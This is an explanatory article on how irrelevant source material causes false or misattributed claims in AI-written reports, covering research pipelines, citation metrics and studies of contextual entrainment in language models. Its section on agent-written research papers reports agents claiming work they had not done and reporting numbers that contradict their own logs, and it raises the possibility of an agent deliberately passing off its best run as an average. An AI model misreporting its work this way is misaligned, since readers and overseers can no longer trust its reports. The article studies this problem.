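# Context bleeding: how irrelevant source material causes false and misattributed claims in AI-written reports

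## What context bleeding is and where it arises in report writing

Context bleeding is an error in reports that AI language models write from many sources. Material that belongs to one section, subject or source changes a passage about something else, making the passage false, or leaving it true but credited to the wrong document. Deep research systems are especially prone to it. They use one or more AI agents to search the web, collect evidence and write a long report with citations. A single report may draw on a hundred web pages, many of which describe similar things, such as rival products, successive surveys or trials of the same drug.

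In an invented example, a system is writing a review of a drug that prevents relapse, and it has two sources. Source 1 reports that relapse fell 12% in trial A, which had 400 patients. Source 2 reports that relapse fell 31% in trial B, which had 90 patients. Bleeding between the two sources can produce several wrong sentences.

| Error | Sentence in the draft | Source cited | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
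| Foreign fact | In trial A, relapse fell 31%. | Source 1 | The figure belongs to trial B, so the sentence is false. |
| Wrong citation | In trial B, relapse fell 31%. | Source 1 | The sentence is true, but Source 1 is about trial A. |
| Merged claim | A trial of 400 patients found a 31% fall in relapse. | Sources 1 and 2 | Each half is true of one trial. No trial had both. |

All of these are misattributions, because the draft assigns a fact from the material to the wrong subject, experiment or source. Such errors are harder to catch than an invented number, since a reader who searches the sources for "31%" will find it. The merged claim probably does the most harm, because it presents the small trial's result with the large trial's sample size.

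### What the model has in view when it writes

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is all the text a model can read at once while it writes, including its instructions, the documents it was given and its own draft so far. Windows used to be small. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) ran most of their experiments on a version of ChatGPT with a window of about 4,000 tokens, which had room for five passages of 100 words each. By 2025, GPT-4.1 had a window of one million tokens and Llama 4 had one of ten million, according to the retrieval company Chroma. A developer can now give the model every source for a report at once, which is often the easiest approach to build.

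The model writes one token at a time. For each new token, it weights the earlier tokens in the window by how relevant they seem and draws information from them in proportion. This operation, called attention, has no built-in separation between documents. A heading or dividing line is just more text, and the model has only learned from training that such marks usually separate things. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, call a heading "a writing convention, not a namespace boundary". A namespace keeps the parts of a computer program from interfering with each other. So when the draft reaches "in trial A, relapse fell", the model could write either 12% or 31%, though it usually picks the right one.

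In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the context window before the model writes its answer. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gives a similar description of the commercial search engines it audits. Retrieval gives readers something to check the answer against, but it also puts the figures for trial B next to those for trial A.

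### From search to citation

A deep research system extends retrieval into a series of steps that ends in a written report. *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes the system of the same name, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, in enough detail to follow a fact from web page to finished sentence. Other systems arrange the steps differently, but irrelevant facts can enter the report at most of the same points.

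**Search.** An agent sends queries to a search engine and uses the returned titles and snippets to choose which pages to read. A query about trial A will also return pages about trial B, because both trials involve the same drug and the pages use similar terms. On one set of test questions, WebWeaver saved an average of 112 pages per report. A short summary of each page goes into the planning agent's context window, and the summaries build up as the agent decides what to search for next.

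**Extraction.** A model condenses each page and pulls out quotations and data points. These go into an evidence store, a database outside the writer's context window that holds each extract with an identifier and its source. An extract can lose its subject in the process. "Relapse fell 31%" is accurate as a note on Source 2, but it can be attributed to the wrong trial once it is separated from the trial's name. A single page can also mix subjects. If the introduction to Source 2 mentions the result of trial A, an extract from Source 2 may contain that number rather than one about trial B. In a worked example on Parkinson's disease from Li and colleagues, the summary of one web page goes from a barely noticeable tremor to dementia in a single paragraph.

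**Outline.** The planner drafts headings and lists the identifiers of the relevant evidence under each one. If it puts an identifier under the wrong heading, the writer receives the wrong evidence. Even in a correct outline, some sources still appear under several headings. In the Parkinson's example, the planner listed one page under five sub-headings, from early motor symptoms to the complications of the last stages. The writer covering early signs therefore receives a source that also describes late ones.

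In the simplest design for drafting, the writer model receives the whole evidence store, which for WebWeaver averaged about 67,000 tokens a report. Li and colleagues instead retrieved only the evidence listed for the section being written. This is scoped context, which restricts the window to the evidence assigned to the passage. It removes the largest source of bleeding, but smaller ones remain. If finished sections stay in the window, the model can copy the 31% from the draft of the trial B section into the next one, even if Source 2 is no longer there. Shared background can also spread errors. *CA-RAG* (2026) describes a system that writes each section independently from its own evidence but adds the same description of the overall scenario to all of them, so a mistake in that description can reach every section.

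Polishing prose can also cause context bleeding. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) includes prompts instructing a model to merge related facts into one flowing sentence and combine their citations. This is good style for four facts about one person. But if the model treats trials A and B as one subject, the same instruction produces the merged claim, with two citations that make it look well researched.

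Earlier text on another topic does not always cause errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports a test in which models wrote a biography section on a person's early or personal life, then a 200-word section on the person's career. Accuracy in the career section stayed stable as the length of the first section varied from 100 to 500 words. This is weaker evidence about a context window that holds tens of thousands of tokens and two nearly identical trials, where a number from the wrong trial would fit the sentence just as well.

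**Citation.** Some systems have the model write citations as it drafts. Others add them afterwards, for instance by finding the stored passage that best matches each finished sentence. A sentence about relapse in trial B resembles Source 1 almost as closely as it resembles Source 2, so this matching can produce a wrong citation even when the sentence is correct.

### Errors that look like bleeding

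A wrong number about trial A can come from somewhere other than trial B. Suppose the model writes in its draft that relapse fell 19%, a figure that appears in neither source. The figure may be made up, or it may come from an early report of trial A in the model's training data. Either way, the sentence is a hallucination, meaning a statement that the supplied sources do not support, and a reader cannot tell from the sentence alone where the figure came from.

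It is just as hard to tell where a claim came from in a real draft. WebWeaver's sample report on Parkinson's disease gives the rate of smell loss as approximately 90% of patients, but the citation tags enclose only the words about loss of smell, not the figure. The figure could have come from training data or another page in the evidence store, or it could have been invented. Readers can't tell which from the published example because it masks the text that the writer retrieved.

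Overlooking evidence is a different failure from context bleeding. A draft that says trial A did not measure relapse has missed a fact in the context window, but it has not brought in material from elsewhere. The two failures can be connected, because a model that misses a fact may fill the gap with something nearby. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) shows this on a small scale with models that read images of documents. The models were asked to transcribe a highlighted word that had been distorted. In about 4% of cases, the answer was neither the distorted text nor the original word, and most of those answers were prominent words from elsewhere in the same document. In an article on disruptive innovation, "Leonardo" became "innovation". The same wrong word appeared under all three kinds of distortion, so the model was not partly reading the damaged letters. The study calls this context leakage.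 Copying a word from an image is very different from writing a report, but a model that fails to find trial A's 12% and supplies 31% from elsewhere in its sources would be making the same kind of mistake.

Lastly, the source may be wrong. If trial A cut relapse by 2% but Source 1 misprints it as 12%, a draft that repeats 12% matches its source but is still false, and rearranging the context window won't fix the error.

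### Where the term comes from

In September 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that giving a writer all the gathered evidence leads to "contextual bleeding", in which information from one section wrongly influences another. They credited "Liu et al., 2025", and the only matching entry in their bibliography is *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025). That paper never uses the word "bleeding" and does not discuss one section influencing another.

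The paper studies "contextual hallucination", which it defines as a response that introduces information the supplied document does not support, or that contradicts the document. The test material was summaries of single book chapters, and the researchers put errors into about half of them by having GPT-4o add a made-up sentence or reverse the meaning of an existing one. This is a related but different problem, and the definition would miss one of the errors in the table. With both sources in the window, the context fully supports "in trial B, relapse fell 31%", so the claim is not a hallucination, whichever source the draft cites for it. The version of *WebWeaver* published at the machine-learning conference ICLR (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) kept both the phrase and the reference, although the cited paper does not support the credit it is given.

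The phrase therefore traces back to WebWeaver, which uses it to help explain a design choice. Li and colleagues later say that their system reduces context bleeding, but they measured citation accuracy and overall report quality rather than context bleeding itself. Their description is also narrower than it needs to be, because the 31% could end up in the wrong sentence even if the two trials shared one section.

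A related effect is "semantic leakage", in which irrelevant content in a prompt influences what a model writes. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* and measured the effect in 13 models. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) extends the idea to information the model has been told to conceal. In both cases, what leaks is a theme or association, whereas a misplaced trial result is a specific fact in the wrong place.

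"Instruction bleed" concerns an AI agent's instructions rather than its evidence. Lin and Liu tested an agent that scores how well a CV matches a job, on a scale of 1 to 5. Adding one irrelevant job category to a shared file of rules raised the average score by 0.17 points. Adding an unrelated 200-line module for evaluating recipes had no detectable effect, and no hiring recommendation changed in either case. The study covered one model, one agent and twelve job descriptions, so it shows that such interference can happen but provides little evidence of how often it does.

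### Two measures of citation quality

Liu, Zhang and Liang also supplied the two measures that most later work on citations uses. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Suppose a short draft reads as follows:

- Trial A enrolled 400 patients (citing Source 1).
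- In trial B, relapse fell 31% (citing Sources 1 and 2).
- In trial A, relapse fell 31% (citing Source 1).

The cited sources support two of the three claims, so citation recall is 2/3. Of the draft's four citations, the one for the size of trial A and Source 2 for the result of trial B support their claims. The other two add no support, so citation precision is 2/4.

Citation recall and precision can move in opposite directions. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares citations that a large Llama model wrote for its own answers with citations that a small separate component added to the same answers. The component's citations had lower recall (54.8% versus 61.4%) but higher precision (65.9% versus 58.1%). Adding citations afterward works much worse when the model wrote the answer without seeing the sources. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions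 from memory and then matched a passage to each sentence. Recall and precision were both 26.7%, compared with more than 72% when the model had five passages to read as it wrote.

The two measures do not distinguish the foreign fact from the wrong citation. Both errors score zero on each measure, although the sentence with the foreign fact is false and the sentence with the wrong citation is true. A low score shows that the claim and source do not match, but someone still has to check which of them is in the wrong place.

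The merged claim is harder to judge because each of its sources supports part of it. Liu, Zhang and Liang count partial support towards precision only if the cited sources together support the whole statement and none does so alone. An accurate sentence such as "relapse fell 12% in trial A and 31% in trial B" passes this test because it needs both sources. The merged claim should fail, provided the human judge notices that the 400 patients and the 31% come from different trials.

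Gao and colleagues automated the judgement. Their program joins the cited passages end to end and uses a second model to check whether the claim follows from the combined text. For the merged claim, that text contains a trial of 400 patients and a 31% fall. If the second model wrongly accepts the claim, recall for the sentence goes from 0 to 1. The program marks a citation as irrelevant only when it doesn't support the claim alone and the remaining citations support the claim without it. Neither source supports the merged claim alone, so both citations pass, and precision also goes from 0 to 1.

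## Telling a misplaced fact from an invented one

If a draft about trial A contains an invented 19% and a 31% that belongs to trial B, an editor who checks only whether each figure appears in the sources will delete the 19% but wrongly keep the 31%.

The two errors also need different fixes. When the model invents a figure, it has no evidence for the number, so the fix is to make it leave a gap or to remove any number that isn't in the sources. When the model misplaces a figure, it attaches a number from the sources to the wrong subject, so better record-keeping helps more. For example, extracts can keep the name of the trial, or a program can copy numbers from the record so that the model doesn't retype them.

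Searching the source material for a number shows whether it appears there, but not whether it comes from the result the sentence describes. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes the same problem in research that software has checked. A proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, can correctly accept a theorem that differs from the one stated in the paper being checked.

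### Counting the two errors in papers by AI agents

The most direct count comes from a study of AI agents that ran their own experiments and wrote papers about them. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 unpublished research ideas from ten scientists, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and had nine agents each write a paper on every idea. A language model judged each of the 135 papers four times, and 114 papers failed the integrity check. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed.

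Those verdicts do not show where the wrong numbers came from. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) were able to investigate this in *Beyond fabrication* because the benchmark's release includes each agent's working files. They first went through the 540 judgments criterion by criterion. Papers failed 52% of the criteria on whether the text matched the code, 38% of those on whether numbers traced to recorded outputs, and only about 1% of those on results typed directly into the code. In a typical failure, a paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320.

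Alfaqeeh and colleagues take this as evidence of misreporting rather than fabrication. That reading is a little generous, since the 80 extra rounds never happened. The verdicts also depend on the judge. When the researchers regraded 30 papers with a different model and set-up, 12 passed the integrity check, compared with 6 under the original judge.

The stronger evidence comes from human labels on individual numbers. The researchers sampled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers. For each claim, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries in the agent's result files, and could open other files.

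| Label | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the program extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Leaving out the 45 that were not claims, 53 of 211 numbers lacked support. Of those 53, 47 (89%) had a wrong source.

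The sample was not random, however, because the researchers included extra claims that an automatic checker had approved, in order to test the checker. To correct for this, they divided each paper's claims into approved and unapproved groups and weighted each labelled claim by its group's size divided by the number sampled from that group. For example, if annotators labelled 10 of a paper's 200 unapproved claims, each would count as 20. With these weights, the wrong-source share falls to 81%. The remaining 19% comes from six claims, so changing a few labels could shift it considerably.

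The wrong-source claims included several kinds of mix-up:

| Mix-up | What the paper reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the new model | A standard deviation, which measures spread, from a different run |
| Wrong model | A score of 0.9992 for the new method | The score of the baseline, the method used for comparison |
| Wrong aggregation | An average over three runs | The value from a single run, or an absolute error instead of a relative one |
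| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control | The error for a different arm of the experiment |
| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 for extra quantum operations | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 | A value in the training configuration |

The baseline's score is clearly a real result in the wrong place. The 1.57 is less clear, because its match with a timer could be a coincidence, and coincidences are common in files that hold thousands of numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately altered reported numbers by adding seven to the last digit, about 87% of the altered numbers still matched something. Some invented numbers may therefore have been labelled "wrong source". But the annotators did not accept every match as a source, since at least three of the six "not found" numbers also occurred somewhere in the files.

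The "not found" numbers were also not necessarily invented. Some came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them. The split between 47 and 6 therefore shows only roughly how many numbers were misplaced and how many were made up.

The labels were fairly consistent. Two annotators, both study authors, agreed on 45 of the 48 claims they both labelled, after one of them revised four labels that broke the written rules. That annotator also relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels and gave the same answer for 15. All five changes were towards "wrong source", so the original labels may have missed some misplaced numbers.

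### From presence to provenance

A search for the number alone accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims, depending on the sample. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' introduction presents this as the rate for misattributed numbers, but their calculation also includes numbers that annotators could not find. The high rate is unsurprising because a misplaced number is in the files by definition, and many other wrong numbers match something by chance. For example, the value 0.1000 occurred 24 times in one agent's files.

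The researchers' checker looks for the right source of the paper's numbers. It uses no language model, so it gives the same answer every time. It collects the paper's decimals, percentages and numbers in scientific notation, along with the nearby text or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption. It ignores most whole numbers, which are often counts or years, and any value with only one significant digit. It then lists the numbers in the agent's result files with their labels. It doesn't count the agent's prose or code as evidence, because a number typed there may not have come from an experiment.

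A claimed value *v* with *d* decimal places matches an entry *u* if *u* rounds to *v*, that is, if |*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ. For example, a reported 0.8749 matches the entry 0.87487. For percentages, the program also compares *v* with 100 × *u*, so 8.04% matches 0.0804.

**Scoring the context.** The program compares the set of words around the claim, *C*, with the set of words that label the entry, *E*:

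score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|)

The score is the number of words the sets share divided by the size of the combined set. It is 0 if they share none and 1 if they are identical. The division keeps long, generic labels from scoring well against everything. The program leaves out bulk data, such as long lists of raw measurements, and keeps the best score among the remaining matching entries, which must be at least 0.12.

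In a file full of similar numbers with similar labels, a claim can score well by chance. The program therefore also scores ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with its number raised or lowered by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last digit. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If *k* decoys score at least as high as the real number, the program calculates (1 + *k*)/11 and requires a result of no more than 0.1. This happens only when *k* = 0, so the real number must score higher than every decoy.

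A claim that passes all three tests is "certified". In one paper, a reported entropy of 0.8749 bits matched an entry labelled as half-chain entropy in bits. The match scored 0.38, higher than every decoy, and the annotators agreed that the claim was traceable. In another paper, the best match for a reported result of 0.1000 was a training setting. The match scored only 0.11, so the program did not certify the claim, and the annotators labelled the result as coming from the wrong source.

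The tests protect against different mistakes, as the results for the 211 labelled claims show:

| Tests applied | Claims accepted | Traceable among them | Deliberately wrong numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value occurs anywhere | 208 | 158 (76%) | 87% |
| Value matches outside bulk data and context scores at least 0.12 | 103 | 95 (92%) | 19% |
| The same, plus decoys | 85 | 78 (92%) | 1.3% |

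The context score removes most of the misplaced numbers. The decoys do not improve accuracy on the labelled claims, but they block nearly all the deliberately wrong numbers. The final precision is 78 out of 85, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%. On papers the researchers set aside until the rules were final, 27 of 29 certified claims were traceable.

The checker can still certify a misplaced number if the wrong source has a similar label. Suppose the files contain "trial A relapse reduction: 12" and "trial B relapse reduction: 31", and the draft reads "in trial A, relapse fell 31%". The sentence shares "trial" and "relapse" with the entry for trial B. If "A" and "B" count as words, the score is 2/√(6 × 4), or about 0.41, well above the threshold. No decoy matches either entry, so the program certifies the false sentence. It never checks the entry for trial A, which matches the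 sentence's wording better but holds a different number.

Linking each sentence to an exact passage has a similar limitation. In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) describes a system that summarises several documents and links every sentence to a stored quotation, but notes that the link does not guarantee the quotation supports the sentence. The system may have filled in the wrong name or date when it extracted the claim from its paragraph, or merged two claims that only look alike, such as "30 killed" and "47 killed".

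Re-running an experiment can't settle the matter either. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Text* that code can reproduce a reported number while using a different method from the one in the paper. A number can also have the right label but come from an outdated run. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) describes a project that checked its manuscript for such numbers and separately compared all 77 numerical claims with the result files from its second round of experiments.

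### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker is precise, but it certified only about 23% of the real claims. Most of the rest were fine, so treating an uncertified number as false would usually be a mistake. On the papers set aside for testing, annotators traced 19 of the 31 claims it had not certified, or 57% after weighting. In the development sample, the weighted figure was 72%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed. For 13, the checker found the correct entry but the context score was slightly too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and the extra words reduced the overlap. For 18, a different entry scored best, often a log line or an entry with a vague label. The other six came from dense sets of similar results, where the decoys matched just as well.

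This makes comparisons between agents hard to interpret. The checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers on average but only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's, even though 99% of Opus 5.5's numbers appeared somewhere in its files. The researchers read 14 of Opus 5.5's uncertified claims and found both traceable numbers in crowded sentences and numbers that the agent had calculated while writing, which appeared in no file. The gap suggests that readers can trace Astra's numbers more easily than Opus 5.5's, but it doesn't measure how often either agent's numbers were wrong.

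Shen and colleagues handled missing evidence similarly. They set aside 92 of 188 collections of agent-written reports and code as unverifiable, mostly because data or trained models were unavailable, and did not count them as inconsistent.

A language model can settle more claims than the checker, but it is worse at spotting misplaced numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same written guide, text and candidate entries as the annotators. It recognised 95% of the traceable claims and accepted none of the six numbers that annotators could not find, but it accepted 19 of the 47 with a wrong source. The checker accepted 7 of the 53 unsupported claims. On claims not used for tuning, when both methods judged a claim traceable, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. The researchers suggest using the checker to certify what it can and the language model to sort the rest for human review.

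### Do the same proportions hold for other kinds of writing?

All these agents were reporting their own experiments. Their files hold many similar results, one for each run, model and setting, so the agents have many chances to pick the wrong one. The share of misplaced numbers could be quite different in reports based on web pages, because prose on the web usually names its subject and the model may also remember figures from its training.

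The study also doesn't show that irrelevant text in the context window caused the errors, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared finished papers with files and did not vary what the agents could read as they wrote. A script that reads the wrong column could also report a standard deviation as a mean, and an agent could deliberately present its best run as an average.

Summaries of several documents are closer to web reports, but early work on them measured something broader. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave five models sets of two to ten news articles or conversations and asked for bullet points on one subtopic. GPT-4o had written the documents from lists of facts, so the researchers knew which facts belonged in each summary. Another model compared the bullet points with these facts. The hallucination rate, which was the average share of bullet points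 that matched none of these facts, reached 45% for news and 75% for conversations.

The researchers counted a true statement on the wrong subtopic as a hallucination. A bullet point that merged two ideas could also count, even if the documents supported both. The paper's statement that "up to 75%" of the content was hallucinated therefore does not mean that models invented three-quarters of it. When the researchers read more than 700 bullet points themselves, they found few inventions. The table gives the range across models for summaries of two news articles. The shares can add up to more than 100% because one bullet point could have several errors.

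| Error type | Meaning | Share of each model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pedantic | Correct but uninformative, such as a restatement of the topic | 16–79% |
| Instruction inconsistency | Off the subtopic, repeated, or not shared between documents when the prompt required it | 23–87% |
| Context inconsistency | A distorted detail, such as one person's opinion presented as a general claim | 9–36% |
| Fabrication | Contradicted or unsupported by the documents | 0–9% |

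An off-topic bullet point resembles context bleeding, but Belem and colleagues did not separately count facts that models had moved from one document's subject to another's.

Later studies also found that models often mishandle the text they are given. *HALoGEN* (2025) reports that 83% of the hallucinations in summaries by its more capable models came from processing the supplied text incorrectly, and 17% from adding an outside fact. One small model, OLMo 7B, produced 11 of the 17 outside-fact errors. The 83% covers more than misplaced facts, though, because it also includes plain misreadings.

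In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on up to 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers. Most did not involve invented names or numbers, although several contained made-up quotations. More often, the tools presented an opinion, such as a senator's, as fact without naming its source, or described a document's purpose without evidence. The sample was small and one author did all the labelling, but checking only names and numbers would miss many of these errors.

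The problem persists in newer models. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks that included summarising several documents. Readers still rated human summaries as more faithful than the models' summaries. The researchers also caution that checking a summary only against its source treats correct background knowledge and fabrication as the same error.

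In some settings, invented facts are clearly more common than misplaced ones. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, trained a small Mistral model further on financial text and asked it to summarise company reports. The share of summaries containing invented sums of money rose from 5.4% before the extra training to 82.5% after it, and adding practice with financial questions and arithmetic raised it to 90.8%. The same amounts, such as $3.3 billion, kept appearing in summaries of unrelated reports. The model had apparently memorised them in training, so searching the source report for the number would usually catch the error.

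## Why irrelevant text changes what a model writes

Researchers test whether irrelevant text causes errors by asking a model the same question with and without an extra sentence in front of it. The questions are usually short, such as "What is the capital of Germany?" Most of the models are small and openly available, so researchers can also measure what the extra sentence changes inside them and switch off the parts that seem responsible.

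### How a model chooses the next token

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If ℓ(*t*) is the logit of token *t*, then

P(*t*) = e^ℓ(*t*) / (the sum of e^ℓ over the whole vocabulary)

Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds relative to any other token by about 2.7, and raising it by 4 multiplies them by about 55. Irrelevant text can therefore make the right answer less likely by lowering its logit or by raising another token's.

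The model calculates the logits in layers. Each token in the window has a vector, a list of numbers that starts out representing the token alone. In every layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to this vector, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds associations learned in training, such as facts about Germany. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into logits.

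The heads' outputs add up, so a researcher can estimate how much one head raised or lowered a token's logit, or set that head's output to zero and run the model again. Most of these studies include Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads (32 in each of its 32 layers).

### Words in the context become more likely

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models give a higher logit to tokens that have already appeared in the context, even random ones. They named this effect contextual entrainment. They tested it by placing different kinds of text before questions from a dataset of simple facts. The table gives the average changes for Llama 3.1 8B, with examples for the question of what colour mangoes are on the inside.

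| Text before the question | Example | Change in the distracting word's logit | Change in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related fact | On the inside, bananas are white. | +4.08 | +0.75 |
| Irrelevant fact | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | +4.92 | −1.23 |
| Random word | Promotion | +4.01 | −1.17 |

An irrelevant fact made the distracting word about 30 times as likely on average, but this raised its probability only from 0.008% to 0.25%. A related fact raised it from 0.5% to about 3%.

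Of the three, the related fact is most like trial B's result in a report on trial A, because it answers the same question about a different subject. It also helps by showing the model what kind of answer to give. Llama 3.1 8B's top choices for completing "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but they shifted to Spanish when a sentence about the main language of Russia came first.

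False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. The false sentence "On the inside, bananas are green" raised the logit of "green" by more than the true sentence raised the logit of "white". The false sentence was about bananas, so it did not contradict the right answer about mangoes.

Entrainment differs from induction, a better-known form of copying in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. Entrainment needs no such cue, as the random words show. A report on two similar trials would probably trigger both. When the model writes "relapse fell" about one trial, induction would make 31% more likely because that figure followed the same words in the source on the other trial, and entrainment would make it more likely simply because it appeared in the context.

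### Switching off the entrainment heads

To find the attention heads responsible, Niu and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to learn which heads in Llama 3.1 8B to turn off. The procedure favoured combinations that raised the right answer's logit relative to the distracting word's, and it penalised turning off more heads. It searched for combinations because testing one head at a time would miss interactions between heads.

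For questions about capital cities, the procedure selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. Without any added text, the distracting city ranked about 1,757th on average among the possible next tokens. Adding the text moved it up to 38th, and switching off the 36 heads moved it back down to 1,290th. The right answer stayed at an average rank of 1.00, so the added text didn't change the model's top prediction. Switching off the heads had little effect on other tasks, such as correcting spelling or translating words.

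The search found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each of 15 types of fact, so Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to the type of fact. However, the results also differed when they repeated the search five more times on the same capital-city questions. Each run selected 60 to 96 heads, and any two runs shared only 32% to 55% of the heads that either selected. This overlap is far more than chance would produce, but some of the difference between types of fact could come from the search itself.

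Later work found more overlap. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) ran the search on 19 types of fact separately and then on a mixture of them. Of the 80 heads selected from the mixture, 75 appeared in at least one of the separate searches. Switching off the mixed set was slightly more effective on average than switching off a set chosen for the type of fact being tested.

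Zheng and Shi's prompts also resemble the confusion between trials A and B, since everything in them is true. One reads "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". In about three-quarters of the test prompts, the model preferred the right answer when the first sentence was left out, and adding that sentence cut the right answer's lead over the distracting one by at least half a logit. The average cut in these cases was 3.86 logits.

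### From single words to whole sentences

In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured whether a whole sentence becomes more likely after it has appeared in the prompt. They calculated the log-probability of each token in the sentence with and without the sentence in the prompt, then averaged the differences. Across six Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, the average increase for true sentences was 2.02. An increase of 2.02 makes a token about 7.5 times as likely.

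The added sentences also changed the answers the models wrote. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions such as which country Tokyo is in. Unlike base models, "tuned" models have had further training to follow instructions.

| Model | No added sentence | True sentence about another subject | False sentence about the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
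| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |

True sentences about other subjects harmed the tuned models much less, and Mistral's tuned version improved slightly. Report-writing systems generally use tuned models, so the results for base models probably overstate the risk. The false sentences are a harder test than the ones about bananas, because a sentence like "Tokyo is part of France" contradicts the right answer.

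An opinion on one question can also affect a model's answer to another. Liu and Chu gave models an opinion on one survey question, such as whether to have immigrants as neighbours, before asking a different one. When a model had originally given a supportive answer, it stayed supportive 82% of the time after a supportive opinion and 73% of the time after an opposing one.

Liu and Chu then looked for entrainment heads shared by several types of fact. They switched off the heads selected in at least 8 of 16 separate searches, which were 2% to 4% of each model's heads. Average entrainment fell from 2.02 to 1.11, but accuracy with a true added sentence rose only from 60.7% to 64.5%, compared with 77.5% without the added sentence.

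Switching off a tailored set for each type of fact almost eliminated entrainment, but accuracy was still only 62.1%. Switching off those larger sets itself lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, even when there was no added sentence. Still, accuracy recovered less than one would expect if copying were the only problem.

### Wrong answers that appear nowhere in the text

Irrelevant text can also cause a wrong answer that appears nowhere in that text. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, gave models prompts such as "Toyota Alphard, produced by Toyota. The original language of A Hunting Accident was". The text about Toyota changed the answer from "English" to "Japanese", although the prompt never mentions Japan.

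When a model is asked for the original language of a film made in French, an irrelevant sentence that mentions Japan can lead it to answer "Japanese". Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model takes the type of answer, a language, from the question and the country from the irrelevant sentence. They checked 500 of the candidate answers that appeared only after irrelevant text was added, and 71% were the right type of answer and reflected some feature of that text. Inside the models, they found one pathway that works from the question and another that brings in the context. Blocking important attention heads in the second pathway could change "Japanese" back to "French".

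Irrelevant text changed 38.3% of Llama 3's answers, but average accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, partly because the model often swapped one wrong answer for another. Errors caused by irrelevant text could be hard to trace in a report, because a reader who searched the sources for the wrong word might find nothing and conclude that the model had made it up.

### How the right answer loses support

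In Niu and colleagues' results, an irrelevant fact raised the logit of "Ottawa" but also lowered the logit of the right answer. Copying alone does not explain the second effect. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) try to explain it in *The Intrusion Pathway*. They distinguish five kinds of context, illustrated with the prompt "The capital of Germany is". The table includes two irrelevant sentences of different lengths.

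| Kind of context | Text before the prompt | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden (gives the answer) | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Random | Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant, short | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

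The longer sentence about computers lowered the logit of "Berlin" almost as much as the false statement about Munich did. A drop of 2.3 cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a tenth against any token whose logit stays the same. However, across the full set of factual questions, short irrelevant text lowered the right answer's logit by an average of 1.45 in Llama 3.1 8B but raised it by an average of 0.52 in Qwen2.5 7B.

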